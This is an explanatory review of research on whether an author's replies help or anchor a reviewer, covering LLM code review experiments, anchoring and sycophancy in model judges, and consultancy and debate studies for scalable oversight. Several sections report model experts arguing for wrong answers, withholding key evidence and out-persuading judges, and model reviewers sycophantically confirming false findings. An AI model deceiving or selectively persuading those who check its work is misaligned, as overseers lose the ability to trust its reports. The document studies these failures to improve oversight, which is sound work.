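# Review by question and answer: whether an author's replies help a reviewer find errors or anchor the reviewer to a wrong view

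## How can an author's reply change a reviewer's verdict?

In review by question and answer, the reviewer may question the author before giving a verdict. Software teams review code this way, and journals review papers this way. Researchers who study AI oversight have adopted it for cases where a person or model must judge another model's output. The author is the person or model that produced the work, and the reviewer is the person or model that examines it. The artifact is the work itself, not what anyone says about it. A reply is the author's answer to the reviewer's question or objection.

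For *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) read and sorted 470 discussions between AI reviewers and developers on GitHub, a site where many software projects keep and review their code. In one, the AI reviewer warned that some code might mishandle an input. A developer answered: "4 lines above is the check and handling for this use case." The AI reviewer had overlooked the check, and looking four lines up would have shown that the code handled the input.

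Now suppose the check four lines up catches an empty value but lets a negative one through. The developer could have written the same sentence in good faith, and a reviewer who believed it without checking would have dropped a correct objection.

### What the reviewer receives

Review designs differ in how much the reviewer gets besides the artifact, and some provide nothing else. In the *PLOS/Mozilla Scientific Code Review Pilot* (2013), reviewers read scientists' code without any contact with the scientists, and most of them disliked this. All but one missed the working relationship that normally surrounds a review. They wanted a dialogue to learn what the code was for, and one comment read, "Discussion catches details that get lost otherwise."

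Researchers often impose this isolation on language models deliberately, a practice they call context separation. The review takes place in a fresh session with no record of how the artifact was made, so that the reviewer does not inherit the author's assumptions. An isolated reviewer has less need to ask the author questions if it can look things up itself. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, gave OpenAI's code reviewer the whole repository and the ability to run code. With this access, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

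A richer design adds the author's defence, which the reviewer can read but not question. Coding agents produce something close to this when they log their plans, commands and test results as they work. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, compared model reviewers who saw only the code with reviewers who also saw parts of this log. Adding the user's request and the agent's messages raised the share of known problems that reviewers found from 23% to 29%, averaged over six set-ups. Some of this gain may come from knowing what the code was supposed to do, because the code-only reviewers did not receive the task description. Luo and colleagues also counted only the known problems that reviewers found, so it is unclear how many false alarms the reviewers raised.

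In other designs, the reviewer asks questions and the author answers them. *Peer Review as A Multi-Turn and Long-Context Dialogue with Role-Based Interactions* (Tan, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes academic peer review as four turns. The reviewers write reviews with questions, the author writes a rebuttal to each review, the reviewers revise their reviews, and a decision maker reads the whole exchange and makes a decision on the paper. In consultancy, a simpler design from AI oversight research, one expert argues for one answer, and a judge who may ask questions decides whether to believe it. In open consultancy, the expert chooses which answer to defend; otherwise the experimenter assigns it.

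Reviewers who question an author usually want the reasoning behind a choice. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) lists missing rationale among the most frequent causes of confusion for code reviewers. It also cites two analyses in which reviewers used questions to request changes, so a question in code review is often a polite way to object.

A human author can usually supply the rationale from memory, but it is less clear what a model author supplies. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) argues that nobody can question a model about its intent as they would a colleague, and that its recorded reasoning may itself be a plausible story unconnected to what happened. In Song's experiment in *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), the "author" is a new session that is given only the artifact and the questions, so its replies are a second reading of the artifact.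 They can still be correct and useful, but they are not testimony about the original author's reasons.

A reviewer can also be given a critic's objections instead of an author's replies. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes a workflow in which one model drafts a program and another reviews it. It tests whether the program is more correct after review, and counts fixes separately from regressions, where the review made things worse. Someone who judges work using a critic's objections sees only the case against it. A persuasive author cannot sway that judge, but nobody corrects the critic's false alarms either.

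In debate, the judge hears from both sides. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, built debates from detective stories with known culprits. Over six turns, two models accused different suspects, each presenting facts, arguing its accusation and then rebutting the other. A human judge who had not read the story then decided who the culprit was. Proponents of debate hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one when an opponent has an incentive to attack it. In consultancy, the expert has no opponent, so only the judge's questions challenge the expert's claim.

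### Four effects of a reply

The most welcome effect of a reply is to clear a false alarm, and model reviewers raise many of them. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate prompts can strengthen a model's tendency to over-criticise correct code. A closer look at the artifact resolves some false alarms, like the one on GitHub. Others depend on what the author intended. In the collection of Cynthia and colleagues, a reviewer complained that an alert was slow to vanish, and the developer explained that this was the desired behaviour, which the reviewer could hardly have learned from the code.

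A reply can also confirm a real error. The author may concede it ("You're right, we need to handle this"), or may confirm it by accident by making a claim that the reviewer can test. Luo and colleagues give an example from cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects. Developers can register a "hook", their own function for converting a given type. A coding agent added a new conversion path and wrote in its log that the path would preserve custom hooks. The reviewer registered a hook that always returned an object with the value 999, then ran the new path on an input of 1 and got back 1, which showed that the path had bypassed the hook. The agent wrote its claim before the review began, so it was not strictly a reply, but a reviewer could test an answer to a question in the same way.

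The same false claim could instead have hidden the bug. A reviewer who suspected that the new path ignored hooks might well have let the matter go after asking the agent and receiving its assurance. This is the third effect, in which the reviewer drops a valid concern because of the reply. The outcome depended on whether the reviewer ran the test.

Finally, a reply can cause a new false alarm. In pilot runs, Song noticed reviewers criticising the author's answers instead of the artifact, for instance by pointing out a type mismatch in a fix the author had suggested. The criticism was fair, but the artifact did not contain that fix, so the finding counted as a false alarm. Song calls this Review Target Drift. In one pilot case it accounted for three of the four new findings in the second round, and telling the reviewers not to review the exchange reduced false alarms only a little.

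### Why a changed verdict is ambiguous

When a reviewer withdraws an objection after a reply, at least three things may have happened.

One way is through anchoring, in which information seen earlier influences a later judgment more than it should as evidence. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on eight language models acting as judges. They attached to each text a fake earlier score, drawn at random from below the pass mark. Although the score held no information about the text, seven of the eight judges gave lower marks when they saw it. The average drop was about 0.05 on a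 five-point scale for code review, against roughly 0.3 for the other kinds of text. That is mildly reassuring for code review, though it rests on five code tasks and on models older than the current ones. The note with the score also labelled the text a revision, so the score may not explain the whole drop.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to, whether or not they are right. Most research on it concerns users who push back on a model's answer; in review, the author takes the user's place. The remaining possibility is justified persuasion, in which the reply gives the reviewer good reasons to change the verdict and the reviewer changes it for those reasons.

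Random scores isolate anchoring because they are worthless as evidence. An author's reply almost always contains some evidence, so it can inform a reviewer and anchor them at the same time. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to control what the reply contains. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) do this with a two-turn test in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. A model answers a question, then receives either bare pressure (someone names a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?") or a reference note with relevant evidence. They call it unsupported-yielding when pressure makes the model abandon a right answer, and rational-updating when evidence makes it correct a wrong one. Classifying a changed answer this way requires the true answer, the model's answer before the message, and the content of the message. A log of withdrawn objections usually lacks the true answer.

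A reviewer can reach the correct verdict after an author's reply without having had good reason to change it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that whether a change of mind is warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer is correct, since good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a bare assertion can happen to be true. *BASIL* (2025) documents a related case in which a model gives new evidence too little weight and social pressure happens to push it towards the rational belief, reducing its error without improving its reasoning.

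This seems right for review too. Someone who accepts "4 lines above" without looking reaches a correct verdict if the check is complete and an incorrect one if it is not, having reasoned in the same way both times. (An author's good track record would be some reason to accept the claim unchecked, but then the record is the evidence.)

### Counting gains and losses

We can at least count the outcomes over many reviews. In an invented example, 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, and the reviewer flags 15 of the wrong ones and 16 of the right ones. Precision, the share of reported errors that are real, is 15 out of 31, or 48%. Recall, the share of real errors that the reviewer reports, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.59. The reviewer judges the other five wrong outputs to be right, and these are called false acceptances.

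The author then replies to every flag, and the reviewer drops 10 of the 16 false alarms and 3 of the 15 correct flags. Of the 18 flags left, 12 are correct, so precision rises to 67% while recall falls to 60%. F1 rises to 0.63, so the replies helped by that measure, but the reviewer now misses 8 errors instead of 5.

The replies removed ten false alarms and lost three real errors, so on a simple count they are worthwhile only if a missed error does less than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. Trębacz and colleagues use a fuller calculation for their code reviewer. The value of showing someone a finding is the probability that it is correct times the resulting saving (S), minus the effort of checking it (V), minus the probability that it is incorrect times the damage of a false alarm (F). Before the replies, the flags in the example are worth 15S − 31V − 16F, and afterwards they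 are worth 12S − 18V − 6F. The replies therefore gain 13V + 10F and lose 3S. If V and F are an hour each, the exchange is worthwhile as long as a caught error saves less than about 7.7 hours, and the time spent asking questions and reading replies lowers that limit. The exchange would be worthwhile for an error like a misaligned button, but not for a security hole.

The balance can differ even within one company. Trębacz and colleagues accept false alarms from the automated checks they use while training a code-writing model, because they want those checks to catch as many mistakes as possible. For the reviewer that developers see, they gave up some recall for precision, since people stop using a noisy tool. Replies like those in the example would suit the developers' tool better than the training check.

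How often the author is right also matters. For example, 60 of the 100 outputs could be wrong instead of 20, while the reviewer still flags 75% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones, and the replies still clear 62.5% of false alarms and 20% of correct flags.

| Invented example | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong, before replies | 15 | 16 | 48% | 75% | 0.59 | 5 |
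| 20 wrong, after replies | 12 | 6 | 67% | 60% | 0.63 | 8 |
| 60 wrong, before replies | 45 | 8 | 85% | 75% | 0.80 | 15 |
| 60 wrong, after replies | 36 | 3 | 92% | 60% | 0.73 | 24 |

F1 falls with the weaker author, even though the replies are no more deceptive than before. It falls because the reviewer has raised few false alarms that a reply could clear up, and many correct flags that a reply could persuade it to drop.

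The GitHub discussions don't show how often real authors are right when they dispute an objection. Of the 470 discussions that Cynthia and colleagues sorted, developers accepted the AI reviewer's point in 114, defended the code as intentional in 112 and called the suggestion incorrect in 67. These categories are based on what the developers wrote, so they don't establish who was right. The sample also includes only comments that nobody had marked as resolved, which leaves out the majority that developers did resolve.

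## What happens when an author's answers are added to a language model's review?

In March 2026, Song tested whether an author's answers help a model review an artifact. The test used 30 artifacts: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Song planted five errors in each, 150 in total, and so knew which objections were right.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reports an earlier experiment on the same artifacts and gives examples of their errors. A Python program meant to count working days skipped Sundays but not Saturdays. One of the presentation scripts credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created. Every artifact had one error of each of five kinds: a wrong fact, an internal contradiction, something unsuited to its intended setting, a passage that readers could misunderstand, and an omission.

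Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the artifacts and played every role in the reviews, always in separate sessions. Each review began with a session that saw only the artifact and listed the errors it found. In the baseline condition, the review ended there. In the other three conditions, a new session reviewed the artifact again, seeing either the artifact alone, the artifact and questions raised after the first review, or the artifact, the questions, and the author's answers. The effect of the answers is the difference in results between the last two conditions.

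A program matched findings to the planted errors by line number and shared wording. It counted the first finding that matched an error as true, later matches to the same error as duplicates, and findings that matched no planted error as false alarms. Song ran each condition three times per artifact, except the second review from scratch, which ran once. The table gives averages per artifact.

| Condition | All findings | True findings | False alarms | Duplicates | Precision | Recall | F1 |
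|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 9.3 | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 0.297 | 0.529 | 0.376 |
| Second review with questions | 15.4 | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 0.197 | 0.591 | 0.293 |
| Second review with questions and answers | 15.2 | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 0.204 | 0.607 | 0.303 |
| Second review from scratch | 18.4 | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 0.168 | 0.620 | 0.263 |

### What the second review added

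A second review with questions and answers lowered F1 from 0.376 to 0.303. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 0.040 to 0.105, so chance is an unlikely explanation. F1 fell whether the matching program was strict or lenient. The single review had the best score of all four conditions on 25 of the 30 artifacts.

The second review found more errors, raising recall from 53% to 61%. On average, it found 0.37 planted errors that the first review had missed but added 3.24 false alarms, or about nine for every new error. On one program, the second reviewer reported seven new problems, only one of which was real. The others included complaints about style, speculation about performance and hypothetical edge cases. For half of the artifacts, the second review found no new planted errors. In a pilot with ten artifacts, a third round made the results worse still, lowering F1 from 0.270 to 0.216.

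By a simple count, the second review is still worthwhile if a missed error does at least nine times as much harm as a false alarm, as a missed security hole easily could.

Song's treatment of duplicates also makes the drop look larger. A reviewer that reports the same error twice loses precision, although a repeat does the reader little harm. Without duplicates, F1 recalculated from the averages in the table is about 0.41 for one review, 0.37 with questions and answers, and 0.35 for each of the other two conditions. One review still scores highest, but by 0.04 instead of 0.07.

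Some of the false alarms may also have been real flaws. The model that wrote the artifacts presumably made some mistakes of its own, and a reviewer that spotted one got no credit for it. Song checked 20 borderline cases by hand and judged them all to be false alarms, but the experiment produced more than two thousand.

### Does a second round create pressure to report something?

Song attributes the extra false alarms to pressure to keep finding errors. On this account, the reviewer has already found the errors it can by the second round, but the prompt still asks for new ones, so it makes some up. Song's earlier experiment offers some support. When a model reviewed its own work a second time in the same session, with its first review in view, it reported more problems but no more real ones. However, those counts include a run that Song later excluded.

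The results from the reviewers that started from scratch are hard to reconcile with this explanation. That condition had the most false alarms, even though these reviewers did not know about the first review and so were under no more pressure than the first reviewers. Its 18.4 findings per artifact are almost exactly twice the 9.3 of a single review, as we would expect if both sessions did an ordinary review and Song added the two lists together.

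The other second reviewers added 3.94 false alarms over the baseline with questions and 3.24 with questions and answers, fewer than the 5.23 that a single review produced. True findings fell much further, from about 2.7 in the first round to fewer than 0.4 new ones in the second. On average, more than two of the five planted errors were still undiscovered, but the model had run out of errors it could find.

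Pressure may still play a part. A direct test would compare a prompt that asks for new errors with one that lets the reviewer report none, but Song did not run that test.

### What the answers added

The answers themselves made no detectable difference. F1 was 0.303 with them and 0.293 without, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.014 to +0.034. So the answers could have improved F1 by up to about 12% or reduced it by up to about 5%, but a large effect in either direction is unlikely in this set-up.

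Answers may help with some kinds of artifact and hurt with others, which the average would not show. With answers, F1 fell from 0.308 to 0.284 on code, but rose from 0.334 to 0.361 on documents and from 0.238 to 0.265 on scripts. There were only ten artifacts of each kind, so these differences may well be noise.

Song nevertheless concludes that more information helps once there is a second round, because F1 is 0.263 from scratch, 0.293 with the questions, and 0.303 with both the questions and the answers. The increase from 0.263 to 0.303 is statistically significant, but roughly half of it disappears if duplicates don't count. The increase from 0.293 to 0.303, which is the relevant one for an author's replies, is not significant.

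These answers were unlikely to achieve much. The session that played the author had not seen the artifact before, so it had no private knowledge to pass on. It was also the same model as the reviewer and probably overlooked many of the same errors. It had no stake in getting the artifact approved, and in one pilot case it answered a question by suggesting a fix.

A real author might help most with the errors that reviewers are worst at finding. In the first version of Song's earlier experiment, reviewers in a fresh session found 48% of the wrong facts but only 13% of the errors about the intended setting. An author who knows where a program will run can tell the reviewer, while the simulated author could only guess.

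### Could an answer remove a finding?

One of Song's research questions was whether the author's answer helps or anchors the reviewer. The final score apparently included everything the first reviewer had reported, so it seems an answer could not remove a finding, whether false or correct.

The false-alarm counts don't confirm this, even though they add up. A single review produced 5.23 false alarms and the second round added 3.24, which makes the 8.47 reported for the full exchange. But in all three two-round conditions, the second-round figure equals the total minus the baseline's 5.23, so the sum always matches.

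The true findings are better evidence, because Song reports how many the first round produced in each condition. In the full exchange, the first reviewers found 2.67 planted errors and the second reviewers found 0.37 new ones. These add up to 3.04, and the reported total is 3.03. The numbers fit just as closely in the other two conditions. The second reviewers also received the artifact and the exchange, but they had nothing to withdraw, because they apparently didn't receive the list of first-round findings and their prompt told them to look for new errors. For the reviews from scratch, Song explicitly states that the score pools both rounds.

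Pooling is by far the most likely interpretation, though one detail fits it less well. At the most lenient matching setting, recall was higher for one review than for the full exchange, which should rarely happen if the full exchange keeps everything from its first round.

If so, the experiment tested whether an author's answers help a reviewer find more errors, but not whether they help it judge the errors it has already listed. For example, if the first reviewer had complained about a missing check and the author had pointed to that check four lines up, the complaint would still have counted as a false alarm in the score. Likewise, a false assurance from the author could not have removed a correct finding.

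Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, let a second session reject findings in a pilot with three of the artifacts. The first session reviewed the artifact. The second saw the findings with the reasoning behind them and marked each as confirmed or rejected, and a third made the final decision on the confirmed ones. The second session confirmed all 15 findings and the third accepted them all, so F1 stayed at 0.329. With 15 findings and 15 planted errors, that F1 means only about five findings matched a planted error. The other ten or so, which the second session also confirmed, were false alarms, at least by Song's scoring.

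Song calls this sycophancy. That may be right, but no session judged the findings without seeing the first reviewer's reasoning, so the findings may have looked reasonable on their merits. Nobody defended the artifact either. An author's reply might help such a reviewer reject a false alarm. Or the reviewer might accept the reply as readily as it accepted the findings, and drop correct objections too.

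### Reviewing the conversation instead of the artifact

Answers can also distract a reviewer, as with the Review Target Drift in Song's pilot runs. The reviewers were partly following the original prompt, which instructed them to "also verify whether the author's answers are correct".

Song then rewrote the prompt to describe the answers as reference material, ask for new errors in the artifact itself and tell the reviewer not to criticise the exchange. In the pilot, false alarms fell from 11.4 to 10.5 per artifact, or 8%. Song suspects that they persist because the model spreads its attention over a conversation whenever one is present, whatever the instructions.

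The main experiment, which used the new prompt, suggests that drift was no longer the main problem. Reviewers that saw answers had fewer false alarms (8.47 per artifact) than those that saw only questions (9.17) or only the artifact (9.70). Reviewers that saw no answers cannot have been criticising them, so most of the extra false alarms must have had another source.

For people who want to use question and answer anyway, Song suggests that reviewers list problems with the artifact separately from problems with the conversation. Song also suggests giving the second reviewer a summary of earlier findings instead of the conversation, but tested neither idea. Separate lists seem better when the author proposes fixes, because a mistake in a fix matters if the author is about to apply it.

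### Pooling and voting

The lowest and highest F1 scores in the experiment both came from independent reviews. Song got 0.263 by pooling two reviews and 0.393 by keeping only the findings that at least two of three reviews reported.

Pooling two reviews catches more real errors than a two-of-three vote, but it also collects the false alarms from both reviews. The vote removes most false alarms. If each review independently reports a given problem with probability p, the pool includes it with probability 1 − (1 − p)², and the vote keeps it with probability 3p² − 2p³. A real error that 60% of reviews report has an 84% chance of appearing in the pool and a 65% chance of surviving the vote. For a false alarm that 10% of reviews raise, the chances are 19% and 3%.

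Voting is less useful for errors that are hard to spot. If only 30% of reviews catch an error, voting reports it 22% of the time, which is less often than a single review would.

Sessions of the same model are not fully independent, either. If every planted error were equally easy to find, two reviews that each find 53% would together find 78%. The pooled reviews found only 62%, so the two sessions must have largely found and missed the same errors. Sessions can also raise the same false alarms, and a vote cannot remove a mistake that most of the reviewers make.

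Agreement between reviewers also lowers the score for pooled reviews and raises the score for voting. When two pooled reviews report the same planted error, Song counts a duplicate and precision falls. The pooled reviews produced 5.60 duplicates per artifact, which explains part of their low score. Under voting, a planted error stays on the list when two reviews report it.

Song found that the vote beat the full exchange (0.393 against 0.303), but reports no test against a single review (0.376), which needs a third of the computing. The vote's advantage over a single review is therefore unproven. In a fairer comparison, where both designs vote, three runs of the full exchange combined by the same rule scored 0.311, so leaving out the second round still has an advantage.

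A second reviewer may be more useful if it looks for something different. Song had fresh sessions check a draft of *Cross-Context Review*. One found 15 errors, including figures in the abstract that did not match the tables. A later session checked mainly the references and found wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 entries, a kind of error the previous session had missed. This is only an anecdote, and Song gives no count of false alarms.

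### The correction to the earlier experiment

The multi-turn experiment builds on an earlier claim that Song has since partly withdrawn. The claim was that a model reviews an artifact better in a fresh session than in the session that produced it. (Other research had already found that models seldom correct their own errors without outside feedback.)

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song compared four ways to review an artifact that a language model had produced. In the first version of the paper, a new session given only the artifact had an F1 of 28.6%. A new session also given the original request scored 23.8%, while the original session scored 24.6% when it reviewed the artifact once and 21.7% when it did so twice. The artifact-only review's lead over each of the others was statistically significant, but the tests used only one of the three runs.

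In the second version, Song excluded a run because its origin was uncertain. The surviving records do not include the model's raw output, which makes such questions hard to settle. A single review in the original session now scores 27.1%, so the fresh session leads by 1.5 points instead of 4, and the lead is no longer significant. Its lead over the session that was given the request is not significant across runs either. Only its lead over a repeated review in the original session is still significant (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple tests). Song now advises only that someone who wants a second review should get it from a fresh session.

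Even this result could partly reflect a difference in language. Reviewers in the original session wrote in Korean, like the artifacts, while those in new sessions wrote in English. The model may reason better in English, which would favour the new sessions. But the matching program compared findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed some correct findings written in English. Song cannot tell which effect is larger.

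The multi-turn experiment avoids this problem because about 95% of the output in every condition was in Korean. Its main results don't depend on the withdrawn claim either, since all of its reviewers worked in fresh sessions. But a single review scored 0.376 in this experiment and 0.286 in the earlier one, with the same model and artifacts. Song attributes the increase to a better matching program, but the reviewers also reported 9.3 findings per artifact instead of 4.5, and a matching program cannot change how much a reviewer reports. The reviews must have changed too, perhaps because of the language or the software that ran the sessions. Absolute scores from the two experiments are therefore not comparable.

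Before the correction, the results suggested that even knowing the original request makes a reviewer worse, which would make an author's explanations risky too. The corrected results leave open whether such explanations are risky. They also remove an apparent conflict with Luo and colleagues, whose model reviewers found more of the known problems when they saw the user's request and the agent's messages.

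In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song still cites the original four-point lead, along with two other experiments, as evidence that language models can't check work effectively unless what each reviewer sees is restricted. Without that lead, the conclusion rests on a pilot with three artifacts and on the multi-turn experiment. The multi-turn experiment is hard to count as support, because second reviewers that saw the questions and answers did no worse than those that saw only the artifact.

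### Evidence from real code reviews

The multi-turn experiment appears to have no corrected version and no independent replication. The closest evidence from real reviews is in *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test built from 2,269 GitHub code review tasks in which people had gone through several rounds. A model receives the current code changes and the discussion so far, and must list the defects and label each as new, still open, resolved or reopened.

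The models did worse as the number of rounds grew. They forgot defects from earlier rounds and confused old or resolved defects with new ones. Song's two-round exchanges hardly tested this kind of memory, so long conversations may cause problems that short ones do not. But later rounds also involve more code changes and a longer history, so the decline is weak evidence about the effect of the authors' replies.

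This test provides limited evidence about replies because Zheng and colleagues kept only reviews in which authors had responded to feedback with new code. They also count a defect as resolved only when a code change fixes it, and none of the four labels fits an objection that an author clears up with an explanation alone.

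## What happens when a judge questions one expert who argues for an answer?

The simulated author in Song's experiment knew nothing that the reviewer didn't and had no reason to defend the artifact. Real authors usually know more than their reviewers and want their work approved. The closest large body of evidence on such authors comes from studies of consultancy, in which a judge questions a single expert.

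A session begins with a question and two possible answers, only one of which is correct. The expert, called the consultant, argues for one answer, then replies to the judge's questions and objections for a set number of rounds or until the judge has heard enough. In the usual version, the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

The consultant's role is similar to the author's and the judge's to the reviewer's, but their tasks differ. The judge chooses between two answers instead of looking for errors, so these studies report accuracy, not precision and recall. In most of them, the judge also can't see the text that the question is about, whereas a code reviewer can check the code when an author replies "4 lines above".

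### Human experts in 2023

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people answer hard questions about science fiction stories they had not read. The stories were about 28,000 characters long on average, and because they were fiction, general knowledge barely helped.

A consultant could write 1,500 characters per turn, including up to 500 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations so the judge knew they were genuine, but the judge couldn't see the surrounding text of the story. In a debate, two experts defended opposite answers and split the same character limits. Judges used their turns to ask questions, explain their understanding of the exchange so far, or tell an expert what still needed proof. They could stop at any time, and each extra round slightly lowered their score.

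The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both experts and judges. In other sessions, OpenAI's model GPT-4 was the expert and a person was the judge. The table gives the share of sessions in which the judge chose the correct answer.

| Expert | Debate | Consultancy | Consultancy, consultant right | Consultancy, consultant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% | about 88% | 60% |
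| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 74% | 87% |

(The 88% is a calculation from the other two figures in its row, assuming that half of the consultants were right.)

With human experts, judges did better in the 154 debates than in the 96 consultancies, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The comparison was not tightly controlled, because Michael and colleagues added consultancy in June 2023, about four months after the debates began, and the group of experts changed during those months.

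The 74% combines two different results. Judges rarely rejected a human consultant who was right, but a consultant who was wrong convinced them 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that misled the judge, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant (their percentages imply 13 of 25 cases). A consultant could hide evidence while quoting accurately. Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did, 5.8% against 3.5%, but they alone chose which parts. An opponent in a debate could quote the missing passage, whereas the judge in a consultancy had to suspect that it existed and ask for it, which sometimes worked.

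Judges were also overconfident. Their score depended on the probability they gave to the correct answer, and a confident mistake lowered it sharply. A judge who said "50-50" at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Judges in the human consultancies averaged −1.24, and would still have averaged slightly below −1 without the penalty for extra rounds. They were right about three times in four, and would have scored about −0.83 if they had stated 74% confidence in their answer every time.

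GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern, and judges did better when it defended the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was bad at lying, and that judges who caught it in a lie knew which answer was right. An honest consultant gives the judge no lie to catch, so the judge may always have some doubt.

### More persuasive models in 2024

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories but made the model experts more convincing. The expert wrote several versions of each argument, and a second model, which like the judge had not seen the story, picked the most persuasive one, regardless of which answer was correct.

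In the main test with people, GPT-4-Turbo acted as the expert and wrote 16 versions of each argument. The 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. People answered 60% of questions correctly without an expert, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. Model judges scored 48%, 54% and 76% in the same three conditions. A judge who believed every consultant would score 50% in this design, so the model judges could barely tell right consultants from wrong ones.

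The model judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The selection process helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest this happened because training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room for improvement in defending wrong ones. In debates, more persuasive experts made the judge more accurate.

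Some of the decline in judges' accuracy under consultancy is arithmetic. In the experiment, a consultant defended both answers to every question, in separate sessions. If the judge sides with the consultant 75% of the time, then even a judge who believes every right consultant must also believe half of the wrong ones, so accuracy can't exceed 75%. If the consultant always wins, accuracy is 50%. Accuracy therefore has to fall eventually as consultants win more often. It is more informative that consultants' win rate rose most when they defended the wrong answer.

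The human judges also struggled with consultants who argued for the wrong answer, unlike the judges who faced GPT-4 in the study by Michael and colleagues. GPT-4 may have looked like a poor liar partly because it conceded. Khan and colleagues found that their own models often did so when assigned the wrong answer, even when instructed not to. Concessions make the judge's job easy, and Khan and colleagues rewrote their prompts repeatedly to reduce them.

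They also read every session in which a human judge had chosen wrongly. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant arguing for a wrong answer. In 14%, the judge had accepted the consultant's answer without plausible evidence. Judges did ask for evidence against the consultant's answer, but they often got none and couldn't easily tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed. A reviewer who asks an author "Is there any input that breaks this?" and hears "no" is in much the same position.

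Another test varied whether experts could quote the story, argue, or do both. Model judges were most accurate when experts could only quote, less accurate when they could do both, and least accurate when they could only argue. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore helped experts defending the wrong answer more than those defending the right one, at least with GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge. The quotations helped only if the judge took into account whether they were real. Under the first prompts, model judges accepted quotations that the software had failed to verify as readily as those it had confirmed, and they stopped doing so only after much more explicit instructions.

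Voting raised the score in Song's experiment, but it didn't help the model judge in consultancies. Taking the majority of several verdicts lowered the judge's accuracy there by up to half a percentage point, though it raised accuracy by 4 points in debates. If one persuasive transcript misleads the judge most of the time, taking more verdicts can't help. Voting did help human judges in both designs, where each judge had seen a separately generated session on the same question.

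### When the expert chooses the answer

Authors normally choose the answer they defend, rather than being assigned one. To get closer to this case, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) studied open consultancy, where the expert chooses its answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the expert, and it and three other models were the judges. In three of the nine sets of questions, only the expert could see the article that the question was about. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the expert saw, as in a review where both sides have the artifact.

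When experts were assigned an answer to argue for, judges again did better with debate than with consultancy. On image questions, judges did significantly worse after a consultancy than with no help. So a motivated expert can leave a judge worse off even when the judge has the same information as the expert.

For open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues reused existing sessions, selecting those in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini gave when asked directly. Gemini's answer was correct for 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of the text questions without one and 71% of the questions about images.

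Judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer, so they were accurate only when it had chosen correctly. When a second expert argued the other side, judges noticed wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

These results rest on fairly few wrong choices. Out of 128 questions in each set, Gemini was wrong on roughly 46 with an article, 100 without one and 37 about images. Those questions were probably also harder than average. Kenton and colleagues give this as the reason judges did worse against consultants who had chosen a wrong answer than against those assigned one.

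An author's honest mistakes probably have the same property. If a bug was hard for the author to see, it may be hard for the reviewer to see too, and the author will defend the code without showing signs of lying. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt told Gemini that its main aim was to win, not "absolute honesty". A sincere author might volunteer a doubt that this consultant would have withheld.

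### The dispute over the baseline

Researchers disagree about which version of consultancy is the fair comparison for debate. Suppose the judge believes a share *a* of the consultants who are right and a share *b* of those who are wrong. If half of the consultants are wrong, the judge's accuracy is

½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*).

It depends only on the gap between *a* and *b*, which measures how well the judge tells right from wrong. If the expert chooses, and is right with probability *q*, accuracy becomes

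*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*).

If a judge believes everyone, *a* = *b* = 1, and the judge scores 50% in the assigned version. In the open version, with an expert who is right 90% of the time, the same judge scores 90% without detecting any errors.

The assigned version can make consultancy look bad because the experimenter has half of the experts argue for a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes it a weak baseline for debate to beat. In the open version, a good expert can make consultancy look good even if the judge contributes little.

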